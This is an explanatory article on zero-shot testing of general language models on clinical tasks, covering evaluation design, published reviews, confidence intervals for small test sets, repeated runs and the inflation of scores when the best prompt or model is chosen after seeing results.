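# Zero-shot tests of general language models on clinical tasks: why results from small test sets may not hold on larger cohorts

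## What a zero-shot clinical evaluation is, and what most of them have tested

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose models, built for all uses, including medicine. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have put clinical questions to such models in thousands of published studies. In most of these studies, the researchers take some cases whose answers they know, give each case to the model with an instruction, and count how often the model is right. The test is zero-shot if the model receives only the instruction and the case.

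Zero-shot tests are attractive because they need only the cases on which the model will be scored, whereas a hospital that wants a conventional prediction model must first collect and label many past records. A small team can run a zero-shot test in an afternoon, which probably explains why so many of these tests are small. Whether their scores hold for a hospital's whole population of patients depends on what happened at each step of the test.

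### One test, from the cases to the score

Take an invented example. A team at one hospital wants to know whether a general-purpose model can recognise pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, from a short description of the patient. One of its cases reads:

> A 58-year-old man had a knee replacement nine days ago. He has been short of breath since this morning, with a sharp pain on the right side when he breathes in. His pulse is 112 and his oxygen saturation is 91%. His left calf is swollen. The chest X-ray is clear.

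The team can test the model on vignettes or on a cohort. A vignette is a short case written for teaching, examination or research, and its author has already picked out the facts that matter. A cohort is a group of real patients who enter by a stated rule, such as every adult who had a CT scan for a suspected lung clot at one hospital in 2025. It includes dull, confusing and half-documented cases along with the clear ones. The team chooses vignettes and writes a test set of 40, 20 of patients with a clot and 20 of patients without.

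Each case goes to the model with a prompt, an instruction such as "Does this patient have a pulmonary embolism? Answer yes or no." The terms for what else a prompt may contain come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt gives the model only an instruction in ordinary language. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, typically a few dozen in that paper, which the model reads together with the new case. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. Fine-tuning changes them through further training on labelled examples of the task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Zero-shot therefore means only that nobody showed the model how to do this particular task, and its original training may have included any amount of medical text.

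The choice among the three can matter a good deal. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* compares them on the same 358 Spanish-language hospital documents. Eleven models had to find 109 psychiatric symptoms and related concepts, first from the instruction alone, then with up to five annotated examples of the concept, and then after fine-tuning on records from the same hospital. Zero-shot performance was poor to moderate, but a weak zero-shot score doesn't show how well the same model could do with local examples.

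(Researchers also say "zero-shot" of generative models trained on health records, which are a different kind of system: as Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains, they simulate many possible futures for a patient, 20 each in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), and report the share in which the event occurs as the risk.)

A proprietary model stays on its company's computers, and researchers use it through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. The difference matters to hospitals because a model on the hospital's own machines can read records that never leave the building. *MedJev* (2026), a zero-shot test of outcome prediction, kept all its patient data local in this way. Many comparisons use both kinds of model. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*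 (2025), which covers 17 models and both text and images, ran the open models on the researchers' own processors and the closed ones through their makers' interfaces, with one common prompt for each task. A common prompt makes the comparison fairer, although its wording may still suit one model better than another.

A model's output is also partly random, so the same case can get a yes on one run and a no on another. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. A careful team records the temperature, the exact model version, the date and the number of times it asked each question.

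Grading requires a reference standard, meaning the answer the team treats as correct. For a lung clot, it would be the CT scan. Yes-or-no answers are easy to mark against it, but a free-text treatment plan needs a judge, and judges differ. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a jury of three language models to mark free text in *MedHELM*, a large set of medical tests for language models. They checked the jury against clinicians on 56 answers. Its agreement with the clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with one another, at 0.43. That is a respectable result, but the interval around the jury's figure was wide, from 0.10 to 0.69. Both agreement figures reflect the fact that the "correct" answer to an open question is partly a matter of opinion.

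Suppose the model's 40 answers come out like this:

| | Clot on the scan | No clot on the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 18 | 5 |
| Model answers no | 2 | 15 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 33 of 40, or 82.5%. It treats the two kinds of mistake as equal, which no doctor would, since a missed clot can kill and a false alarm costs a scan. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model labels correctly, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the same share among patients without it, 15 of 20, or 75%. (Two other measures, positive predictive value and calibration, concern how far to trust a single yes or a stated probability.)

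If the team asks the model for a probability instead of a yes or no, it can also calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The team pairs every patient who has a clot with every patient who does not, which makes 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the model gave the patient with the clot the higher probability. Ties count as half. If the count is 352, the AUROC is 352/400 = 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC is popular because it does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no, but for the same reason a doctor cannot use it to decide what to do at any particular cutoff.

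Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a fairly typical evaluation in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Infectious Disease Decision-Making*. In October 2025, at a hospital in Hangzhou, they gave ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 250 practice questions for China's specialist examination and ten patient cases. They used the public websites with default settings, gave no worked examples and accepted one answer per question. Three resident doctors completed the same questions and cases. On the 207 easier questions, the models scored between 87.4% and 92.3%, and the residents scored 88.4%. On the 43 complex case questions, the residents earned 76.5% of the marks and the best model earned 66.5%. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference.

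Three senior doctors graded the answers for the ten cases on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them, and the models' average marks for accuracy were high, from 4.33 to 4.60. But Wu and colleagues did no sample-size calculation, describing the work as exploratory, and the cases fall somewhere between vignettes and a cohort. The patients were real, but instead of their records the models were given summaries that one attending physician had drafted and a second had improved. The ten cases included infections of the brain, lungs, urinary tract, spine and eye, with rarely more than one or two of any kind. A set like that can show that the models can handle such summaries, but not how often they would fail on the ward's next hundred patients.

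### Five kinds of task

Recognising a lung clot is a diagnostic task. Published evaluations also test models on answering exam questions, extracting facts from notes, reading images or traces, and predicting outcomes. A score on any one of these tasks is weak evidence about performance on the others.

Examination questions are the easiest to set and mark because they come with an answer key, but they do not resemble most of a hospital's daily work. They also leave little room to measure improvement, since Bedi and colleagues put the best accuracy on MedQA, a standard set of licensing-style questions, at about 99%. Their MedHELM starts from a list of 121 medical tasks in 22 groups, which 29 clinicians helped to draw up. It does not test every task. Its 35 benchmarks, or standard test sets, cover every group, but 15 groups have only one. On these benchmarks, nine models scored 0.74 to 0.85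 on writing clinical notes, 0.61 to 0.76 on supporting clinical decisions and 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work such as billing codes. These scores average several different measures on a scale from 0 to 1, so they cannot be compared directly with the 99% on MedQA, but the ranking of the three kinds of work is still informative.

In diagnostic tasks, the model names the condition from the findings, and the reference standard is a later test, a final diagnosis or an expert panel. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 studies, including one by Maillard and colleagues that used real patients. GPT-4 received the details of 44 patients as part of a prospective study of bloodstream infections. Its diagnosis was correct for 59% of them and its first choice of treatment was appropriate for 64%, but 16% of its management plans were potentially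 harmful.

Extraction is different because the answer is already in the text and the model only has to find it. Language models sometimes do this well. Satheakeerthy and colleagues, in the same review, used an open-weight Llama model zero-shot to screen for surgical wound infections, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 86%. Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues tested a model on infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. Its specificity on real clinical notes was only 35%, but rose to 75% once the researchers supplied the missing parts of the chart. Much of the error therefore came from missing information rather than poor reading.

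In image tasks, the model interprets a scan, an X-ray or a trace such as an electrocardiogram. A reader has to check whether the model received the image itself. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies from late 2022 to the end of 2024, of which 109 tested models on radiology cases. Only 55 of the 109 gave the model an image, while the other 54 gave it text, such as a written account of the findings, so a person had already examined the image.

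Prediction differs from the other tasks because nobody knows the answer when the model is asked, so the reference standard is what happens afterwards. In *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, researchers turned the coded data of 390 patients into ordinary sentences and asked three proprietary models which patients would recover within 12 weeks. Much of what decides such an outcome is missing from the record or has not happened yet, so we should expect lower scores than in extraction, however good the model is. The only prognosis study that Gorenshtein and colleagues found, on deaths from sepsis, reported an AUROC of 0.66.

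### What the published studies have tested

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) is the widest count so far. It used a language model to help sort the papers and identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios and 1,704 (37%) used examination-style tasks. The other 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to use the model or not and then observe the results. OpenAI's models made up about two thirds of all the models tested.

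The count includes all language-model evaluations, not only zero-shot ones. Still, fine-tuning seems to have been rare, at least early on. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, which covers 142 studies, lists three fine-tuned models among about 220 tested.

An earlier review, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), covered 519 studies that had appeared by February 2024 and found that only 5% used real patient data. Nearly half tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions. Almost all (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 1.2% looked at calibration or uncertainty.

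The rise from 5% to 23% is very likely in part a real trend, but the two teams did not count the same things. The *JAMA* review included preprints and left out studies that combined text with images, which removes a good deal of radiology, a specialty where hospital data are common. Definitions also affect the count. In *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched specifically for studies with original health records and found 196 by November 2024, compared with the roughly two dozen implied by 5% of 519. Some papers cannot be classified. Of the 187 studies reviewed in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 24% had used real patient data and another 26% did not give enough detail to tell.

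Chen and colleagues report that at least a quarter of the studies had fewer than 30 cases. The case-based radiology studies that Suh and colleagues reviewed tended to be larger, with a median of 134 cases. Half of them had between 100 and 230, and the full range was 5 to 32,951. Of these studies, 65% used public collections, which may have been in a model's training data, and 27% used hospital data. Across all 246 radiology studies, only 41% printed their full prompts, 28% gave the exact model version, and 23% said how many times they had put each question to the model. Without those three facts, another team cannot repeat the test or tell whether a different score on its own patients comes from the patients or from the set-up.

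Fewer studies compare models with clinicians than headlines suggest, and the results are less one-sided. Chen and colleagues collected 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, in which the models did better 33% of the time. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. Clinicians did not necessarily win the remaining two thirds, since a comparison can end in a tie, as one did in Hangzhou. These comparisons often include very few clinicians. Of the 109 radiology studies, 29 included human readers, typically three. Radiologists differ in their habits, so beating three of them does not show that a model would beat radiologists in general.

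Of the 31 studies in the infectious-disease review by Gorenshtein and colleagues, 21 used vignettes or synthetic cases and 10 used real clinical data. Eleven had fewer than 50 cases. The tests ranged from 6 vignettes to 4,786 patients, and readers can't tell a test's size from a percentage alone. One of the more alarming figures in the review is that GPT-4o got isolation precautions wrong in 71% of patients with sepsis, which was five of the seven patients in the study. The model's choice of antibiotic matched the specialists' in all seven, but that 100% deserves no more weight than the 71% because it comes from the same small sample.

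The review team also rated each study's risk of bias, using a checklist made for diagnostic research with AI, and judged 24 of the 31 to be at high risk overall. Most studies (27) rated well on their reference standard, the answers used to mark the model. But 24 rated badly on patient selection, mainly because they used synthetic vignettes or curated questions instead of taking patients as they came. Gorenshtein and colleagues argue that this may overstate performance, since such cases lack the ambiguity and missing documentation of clinical practice. The argument is plausible, and the central-line study fits it, but the wound-infection study got an excellent result on data from a hospital audit. The 31 studies also differed too much in task, model and measure for the team to pool them, so the review cannot establish how much vignettes inflate a model's performance, or whether they always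 do.

Suppose the hospital later tests the model that scored 82.5% on the 40 lung-clot vignettes on 4,000 consecutive patients who had the scan, and accuracy is 71%. The model may be no worse than before, and the lower score could have several causes. The 40 cases may have been unusually easy for the model, or the team may have tried six prompts and published the best result. Real notes are longer and have missing information, and far fewer than half of real patients have a clot. The company may also have replaced the model between the two tests. Several of these explanations could be true together, and each calls for a different remedy. The second score could also have matched the first, in which case it would be useful to know why the small test was accurate.

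## How far chance alone can move a score on a small test set

Suppose the team in the invented example had drawn its 40 lung-clot cases at random from the hospital's own patients, so that the small test differed from the large one only in size. The two scores could still differ, because some random draws are easier than others. A model that is right for 71% of all the patients will get 33 or more out of 40 random cases right about 7% of the time. That would be unusual for any one team, but it must happen many times across thousands of small studies.

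### The margin of error

Let n be the number of cases and p the share that the model gets right. The standard error estimates how far the score would typically move from one random set of n cases to another:

> standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, because 95% of a bell-shaped distribution lies that close to its centre. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the study in the same way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true value.

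For 27 correct answers out of 30, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points and the usual interval runs from 79.3% to 100.7%. The upper end is impossible. The trouble is that the formula measures the scatter at the observed score, when what matters is the scatter at the unknown true one. Wilson's interval, published in 1927, avoids this. It takes each possible true accuracy in turn, works out the standard error at that accuracy, and keeps every value that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed score. The result is

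> ( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and p and n are as before. The same score of 90% then means quite different things at different sizes:

| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| 270 of 300 | 86.6% to 93.4% | 86.1% to 92.9% |
| 2,700 of 3,000 | 88.9% to 91.1% | 88.9% to 91.0% |

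Ten times as many cases make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For the lung-clot test, the Wilson interval around 33 correct answers out of 40 runs from 68% to 91%, which includes the 71% the hospital later found. Sensitivity and specificity are each based on 20 patients, so their intervals are wider: 70% to 97% for sensitivity and 53% to 89% for specificity.

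A team can turn the calculation round and ask how many cases it needs. If m is the margin it will accept on either side of the score, then m = 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n ), and solving for n gives

> n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If the expected accuracy is 80%, a study needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 cases, for a margin of error of 5 points. A margin of 10 points needs 62 cases, and a margin of 2 points needs 1,537. Studies that check predicted probabilities have their own sample-size rules. At least a quarter of published studies have fewer than 30 cases, which gives a margin of 14 points or more at 80% accuracy. The median radiology study has 134 cases, which gives a margin of nearly 7 points. Gorenshtein and colleagues judged the sample size inadequate in 35% of the infectious-disease studies they reviewed.

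### Rare emergencies

The n in these formulas is the number of cases that the measure uses. If a test set has 60 cases and six are emergencies, the sensitivity for emergencies has an n of six, not 60.

Suppose the model finds all six emergencies. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the fact that a model with true sensitivity s finds six out of six with probability s⁶. Its lower limit is the value of s for which s⁶ = 0.025, which is 54%. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit of 61%. Either way, a perfect result on six emergencies is weak evidence of safety, because a model that misses one emergency in five would still find all six about a quarter of the time. With no misses, it would take 72 emergencies to raise the exact lower limit to 95%, or about 720 patients if one in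 ten is an emergency.

In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 45 published vignettes, of which 15 needed emergency care, 15 ordinary medical care and 15 only self-care. GPT-4 recognised 13 of the 15 emergencies, or 87%, with an exact interval from 60% to 98%. It classed the other two as needing ordinary medical care. That interval is too wide for an emergency department to rely on, even though this test set had a far higher share of emergencies than most.

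### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

The usual interval depends on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of independent results follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers should not rely on it for test sets below a few hundred items. In their main simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 test sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

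A shortfall of 2.5 points is tolerable, but the shortfall is larger in smaller sets and for success rates near 0% or 100%, where a lucky run can make the formula give an interval that shows no uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026), which introduces a free statistics package called evalstats, measured this at 12 true success rates between 2% and 98%. The figures below show how often each nominal 95% interval contained the true rate.

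| Cases | Usual interval | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

Seven of the 12 rates lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, which probably explains why these figures look worse than those of Bowyer and colleagues. When Arawjo instead drew samples from real benchmark results, the usual interval contained the true score 84.9% of the time with 15 cases and 94.9% with 100. Many clinical studies report high scores, though, so the simulation's worse figures are still relevant to them.

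*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the bootstrap as a common way to calculate confidence intervals. The analyst draws cases from the test set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the score. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Resampling cannot add hard cases that a small test set happened to miss. If a model gets 30 out of 30, every resample also scores 100%, and the interval has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 cases.

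For a single score, both papers recommend the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s right answers and f wrong ones, the possible accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval is its middle 95%. For the six emergencies this gives 59% to 99.6%, with a lower limit between the two given above. The exact interval is wider than necessary on average, but some excess caution does little harm when the error is a missed emergency.

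### When "no significant difference" is not equality

Ito and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the consensus of three board-certified physicians. GPT-4 named the right diagnosis in 44 of the 45 vignettes and the physicians in 41. The P value was .38, and the paper concludes that the two were "comparable". But a gap at least this large would be unremarkable whether their true accuracy were equal or differed by a fair amount.

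McNemar's test, which they used, suits cases that both sides have answered. It counts only the cases where one side was right and the other wrong, which should split evenly if neither side is better. The published scores and P value are consistent only with GPT-4 alone being right on four vignettes and the physicians alone on one. The result therefore depends on five vignettes, and five tosses of a fair coin split four to one or more unevenly 37.5% of the time (12 of 32 possible sequences). Bonett and Price's interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired yes-or-no results, puts GPT-4 between 4.5 points worse than the physicians and 17.3 points better.

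The test is even weaker with 30 cases. The exact version of McNemar's test cannot give a P value below .05 with fewer than six disagreements, and if there are exactly six, all of them must go the same way. A model therefore has to score at least 20 points below the physicians on those 30 cases for the difference to be significant. The ten-point gap between the residents and the best model in Hangzhou was also not significant, but this doesn't show that the model performed as well as the residents.

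*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* evaluated two versions of ChatGPT, two symptom checkers and physicians on 30 emergency patients. The first diagnosis was right for 12 patients with ChatGPT 3.5, 12 with the WebMD symptom checker, 10 with ChatGPT 4.0 and 9 with Ada, the other symptom checker. Physicians averaged 47%. The two-patient difference between the ChatGPT versions is too small to show that the older one was the better diagnostician. The Wilson interval for ChatGPT 4.0 runs from 19% to 51%, so that model could have been less than half as accurate as the physicians or about their equal.

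Showing that two scores are equal requires a different test. The team decides in advance how large a difference would matter to patients, then checks whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit. This usually takes far more cases than researchers expect. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) tested whether the gender of the persona named in the prompt changes a model's diagnoses, using 12 cases for each of two diseases. It suggests that 50 to 100 paired cases per disease would be enough to measure the effect or establish its "definitive absence". That seems optimistic, because if two versions of a prompt disagreed on ten of 100 cases, split five to five, the Bonett–Price interval would still extend almost 7 points in each direction.

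Scoring both models on the same cases makes much better use of the patients available. Suppose model A gets 270 of 300 cases right and model B gets 255, a gap of 5 percentage points. If each model had its own 300 patients, the usual interval for the gap would run from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so B might be as good as A. If both had the same 300 patients, and A alone was right on 21 and B alone on 6, the Bonett–Price interval would run from 1.5 to 8.4 points, so A would very probably be better. The second interval is narrower because hard cases tend to be hard for both models, and subtracting one result from the other case by case removes that shared variation.

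Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for such pairs. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case performance and ran much faster, and the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 cases. On small test sets the two methods differ little, and either is much better than comparing two separate percentages. For a P value, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is slightly less cautious.

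A case-by-case table also shows differences that the totals hide. In the triage part of Ito and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and the physicians each got 30 of 45 vignettes (67%) right. But GPT-4 got all 15 of the ordinary cases and only 2 of the 15 self-care cases right, while the physicians got 11 and 6, a difference that a clinic would quickly notice.

### Repeated runs and several questions about one patient

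Because model output varies, careful teams put each case to the model several times, but the repeats don't add patients to the sample. Suppose a model receives 30 cases ten times each, and gets 27 of them right every time and the other three wrong every time. It has given 270 right answers out of 300. Using n = 300 gives a Wilson interval of 86% to 93%, but the test covered only 30 patients, so the correct interval is 74% to 97%.

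Real models are not quite so consistent, so a repeat does add a little information. How much depends on the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between cases and not from differences between runs. With n cases and k runs of each, the answers are worth

> n × k / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

independent cases. Arawjo ran several models five times on each of nine general benchmarks and found a median ρ of about 0.75. At that value, 300 answers from 30 cases are worth about 39 independent cases, and no number of further runs could take the figure above 40.

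Repeats are useful for measuring how stable a model's answers are. When Ito and colleagues put their vignettes to GPT-4 three times, the diagnosis stayed the same in 44 of 45, but the triage level did so in only 36. They reported this as consistency and, correctly, did not add the extra answers to their sample. Most of the studies that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed had asked each question only once, so readers of those studies cannot tell whether the model would have answered differently if asked again.

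*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, using the disagreement between runs to limit the estimated error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method's intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% for the same 1,100 outputs. This helps if model outputs are the main expense, but for a clinical team, another run usually costs very little and another patient with a reliable diagnosis costs a good deal.

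The same caution applies when a test asks several questions about one patient or has several people rate one case. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models zero-shot on 30 vignettes, each in Portuguese and in English, and asked eight clinicians to sort the Portuguese versions into the same three risk groups. That makes 60 outputs per model and 240 clinician ratings, but still only 30 invented patients, five of them in the lowest risk group. The team calculated its intervals by resampling whole vignettes, which correctly keeps all the ratings of one patient together. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the expert panel, GPT-4o scored 0.69, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.84, and the clinicians scored 0.52, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.67. These are bootstrap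 intervals, which may well be too narrow with 30 cases. The title's "approach clinician performance" is a fair description of the scores, but the data would also fit a model clearly better than the clinicians or somewhat worse.

When answers are clustered by patient, an analyst can correct the standard error by adding a term for every pair of answers about the same patient. The term is positive when both answers are better than average or both are worse. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also gives intervals that are too narrow in small sets. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters reached the stated coverage at every size they tried. A simpler and more cautious solution is to give each patient one score and set n to the number of patients.

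### Imprecision and bias

The chance variation described so far can raise or lower a score. Whether small tests make models look better on average than they are is a separate question. The suspicion that they do comes largely from older research on models that researchers had trained themselves, in which small studies reported much better results than large ones.

In depression research, several small studies had reported that a computer could tell depressed patients from healthy people by their brain scans with an accuracy of 80% or more. In a 2018 competition, 49 teams tried the same task with data from 2,240 people and reached 60% to 65%. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, set out to explain the gap. They trained and tested a standard classifier on a balanced set of 1,868 people from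 the competition and got 61%. To imitate small studies, they then drew 1,000 random samples at every size from 4 to 150, and trained and tested afresh on each. In samples of 20, accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%. In samples of 100, the highest accuracy was 75% according to the paper's abstract and 81% according to its results section.

Next they examined the effects of training set size and test set size separately. When they trained a single classifier on 1,254 people and varied only the test set, accuracy still ranged from 35% to 95% in tests of 20 people and from 51% to 79% in tests of 100. When they instead trained on small samples and always tested on 300 people, the inflated scores disappeared, and no classifier trained on 20 people scored above 69%. A larger dataset therefore protected against inflated scores only if it made the test set larger. A dummy classifier that ignored the scans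 showed the same pattern, so the cause was not specific to brains or depression.

The errors that Flint and colleagues call "systematic misestimation" were symmetrical in their own results, and the spread was close to what the standard error predicts. At a true accuracy of 61%, the formula gives 10.9 points for 20 people and 4.9 for 100, and they observed 10 and 4. Their spread should be slightly smaller because they drew the test sets from the same 300 people. The literature is full of high scores because journals and authors prefer them, even though chance produces low scores about as often.

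Small samples can also bias the scores of trained models upward. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, collected 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism and found that reported accuracy fell as sample size rose, with a correlation of −0.70 on a logarithmic scale of size. To see why, they trained classifiers on pure noise, where the true accuracy is 50%. When they chose the input variables or tuned the settings on all the data and then tested on parts of the same data, the scores came out well above 50% because the classifiers had learned chance patterns in the test cases. Some of the excess remained even with 1,000 samples. When they kept the test cases out of every step of development, there was no bias at any sample size.

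By default, a zero-shot model has not been fitted to the test cases, so its score on a random sample of patients is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy. Suppose that accuracy is θ in some population, and n patients are drawn from it at random. The model has probability θ of being right about each patient, so the expected number of right answers is nθ and the expected score is nθ/n = θ. The score therefore equals the true accuracy on average whether the test has 30 patients or 3,000, but it is much less precise with 30.

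If 100 teams each test the same model on 30 random patients, and its true accuracy is 80%, about 12 teams will report 90% or better, about 13 will report 70% or worse, and the average of all 100 scores will be close to 80%. If the published scores average 88%, the small test sets alone cannot explain it. Selective publication, easy cases or test answers that appeared in the training data could have raised the scores.

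A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so it covers none of these causes. Three thousand hand-picked vignettes would give a very narrow interval, but the score might be quite wrong for a hospital ward because the vignettes are not a random sample of any hospital's patients. Similarly, if a language model grades the answers inaccurately, adding more machine-graded cases makes the score look more certain without reducing the grading error. Arawjo shows that statistical tests on a language model's raw grades can indicate differences that do not exist, even when its agreement with human graders is "almost perfect" by the usual standards. The proposed remedy is to have people grade a random subset of at least 15 answers, estimate the model's grading error from that subset, and use the estimate to correct the results for the whole set.

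## Choosing the best prompt, model or study after seeing the scores

A zero-shot score on randomly drawn patients is right on average, provided nobody selected it for being high. Selection happens within a study when a team tries several prompts and reports the best one, and across a literature when journals prefer papers with more impressive results. Scores raised by chance are then more likely to be reported, so random errors no longer cancel out and the reported scores are too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

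### The best of 20 tries

Suppose a team tries four models with five prompts each on the same 50 cases, and all 20 combinations have a true accuracy of 75%. The standard error of each score is 6.1 percentage points. The 20 scores should average close to 75%, but if they are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard errors above 75%, or about 86% (75 + 1.87 × 6.1). With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the best score will be about 77.5%.

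The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of tries and cases, assuming that every combination has a true accuracy of 75% and that their errors are independent.

| Combinations tried | 50 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| 20 | 85.9% | 80.6% | 77.5% |
| 100 | 89.2% | 82.4% | 78.4% |

The first few combinations tried inflate the best score the most. With 50 cases, going from one combination to five adds 7 points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only about 3.

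In practice the errors are not independent, because all the combinations answer the same cases. If the 50 cases happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, and this shared luck has no effect on which combination wins. Only the part of the error that differs between combinations can do that. If ρ is the correlation between the right-or-wrong results of any two combinations, the overstatement shrinks to roughly

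> overstatement with shared cases = overstatement with independent errors × √(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.75, the overstatement is half as large, so the best of 20 combinations on 50 cases would score between 80% and 81%. For any two combinations, one would be right and the other wrong on about 9% of the cases. That share is probably smaller for two prompts that differ by a few words and larger for two models from different companies.

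The lung-clot team, whose model scored 82.5% on 40 vignettes before the hospital measured 71%, might have tried six prompts. If the 40 cases had been a random sample and each prompt was truly 71% accurate, the best of the six would have scored about 80% if their errors were independent, or between 75% and 76% if their errors were correlated at ρ = 0.75. Choosing the best prompt could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

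In real comparisons the models also differ in ability, so luck has less effect on which one wins. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the winner's score is overstated on 14 general benchmarks for tasks such as programming and customer service. The method draws tasks at random from a benchmark, ranks all the models again on those tasks, and measures how far the new winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. The average excess over thousands of draws, rescaled to the full number of tasks, is the estimated overstatement. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for the models being tested on the same cases.

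On two sets of 50 tasks, the correction lowered the leader's score by 3.1 points (from 69.0% to 65.9%) and by 3.9 points (from 86.8% to 82.9%). On a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, it lowered the scores of the two tied leaders by 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also tested the method by choosing the leader on one half of each benchmark and scoring it on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. None of these benchmarks is clinical, but the same arithmetic applies to clinical tests. A clinical team that compares several models on 50 cases and reports the winner's score should expect that score to be a few points too high, and more if the models are about equally good.

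The ranking is less reliable than the score. On the 500 programming tasks, 13 of the 173 entries were close enough to share the top tier. Many clinical papers name a "best" model after testing on only about 50 cases.

### Prompt tuning as a kind of fitting

A team that writes a prompt, looks at the errors, changes the wording and tests again on the same cases is fitting the prompt to those cases, even though nobody trains the model on the task. The test still counts as zero-shot because the prompt contains no worked examples. Tuning and testing on the same cases is also the mistake that let the classifiers of Vabalas and colleagues score well above 50% on pure noise.

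Choosing a prompt leaves far less room for overfitting than training a model, because a choice among six wordings cannot encode the answers to 40 cases. The risk grows when somebody writes the prompt to fix particular errors. If the model missed the clot in the man with the new knee, the team might add "suspect a clot in anyone who has had joint surgery in the past month". That instruction is sensible and will help with that vignette, but the original 40 cases cannot show whether it helps with the hospital's other patients, many of whom had joint surgery and have no clot.

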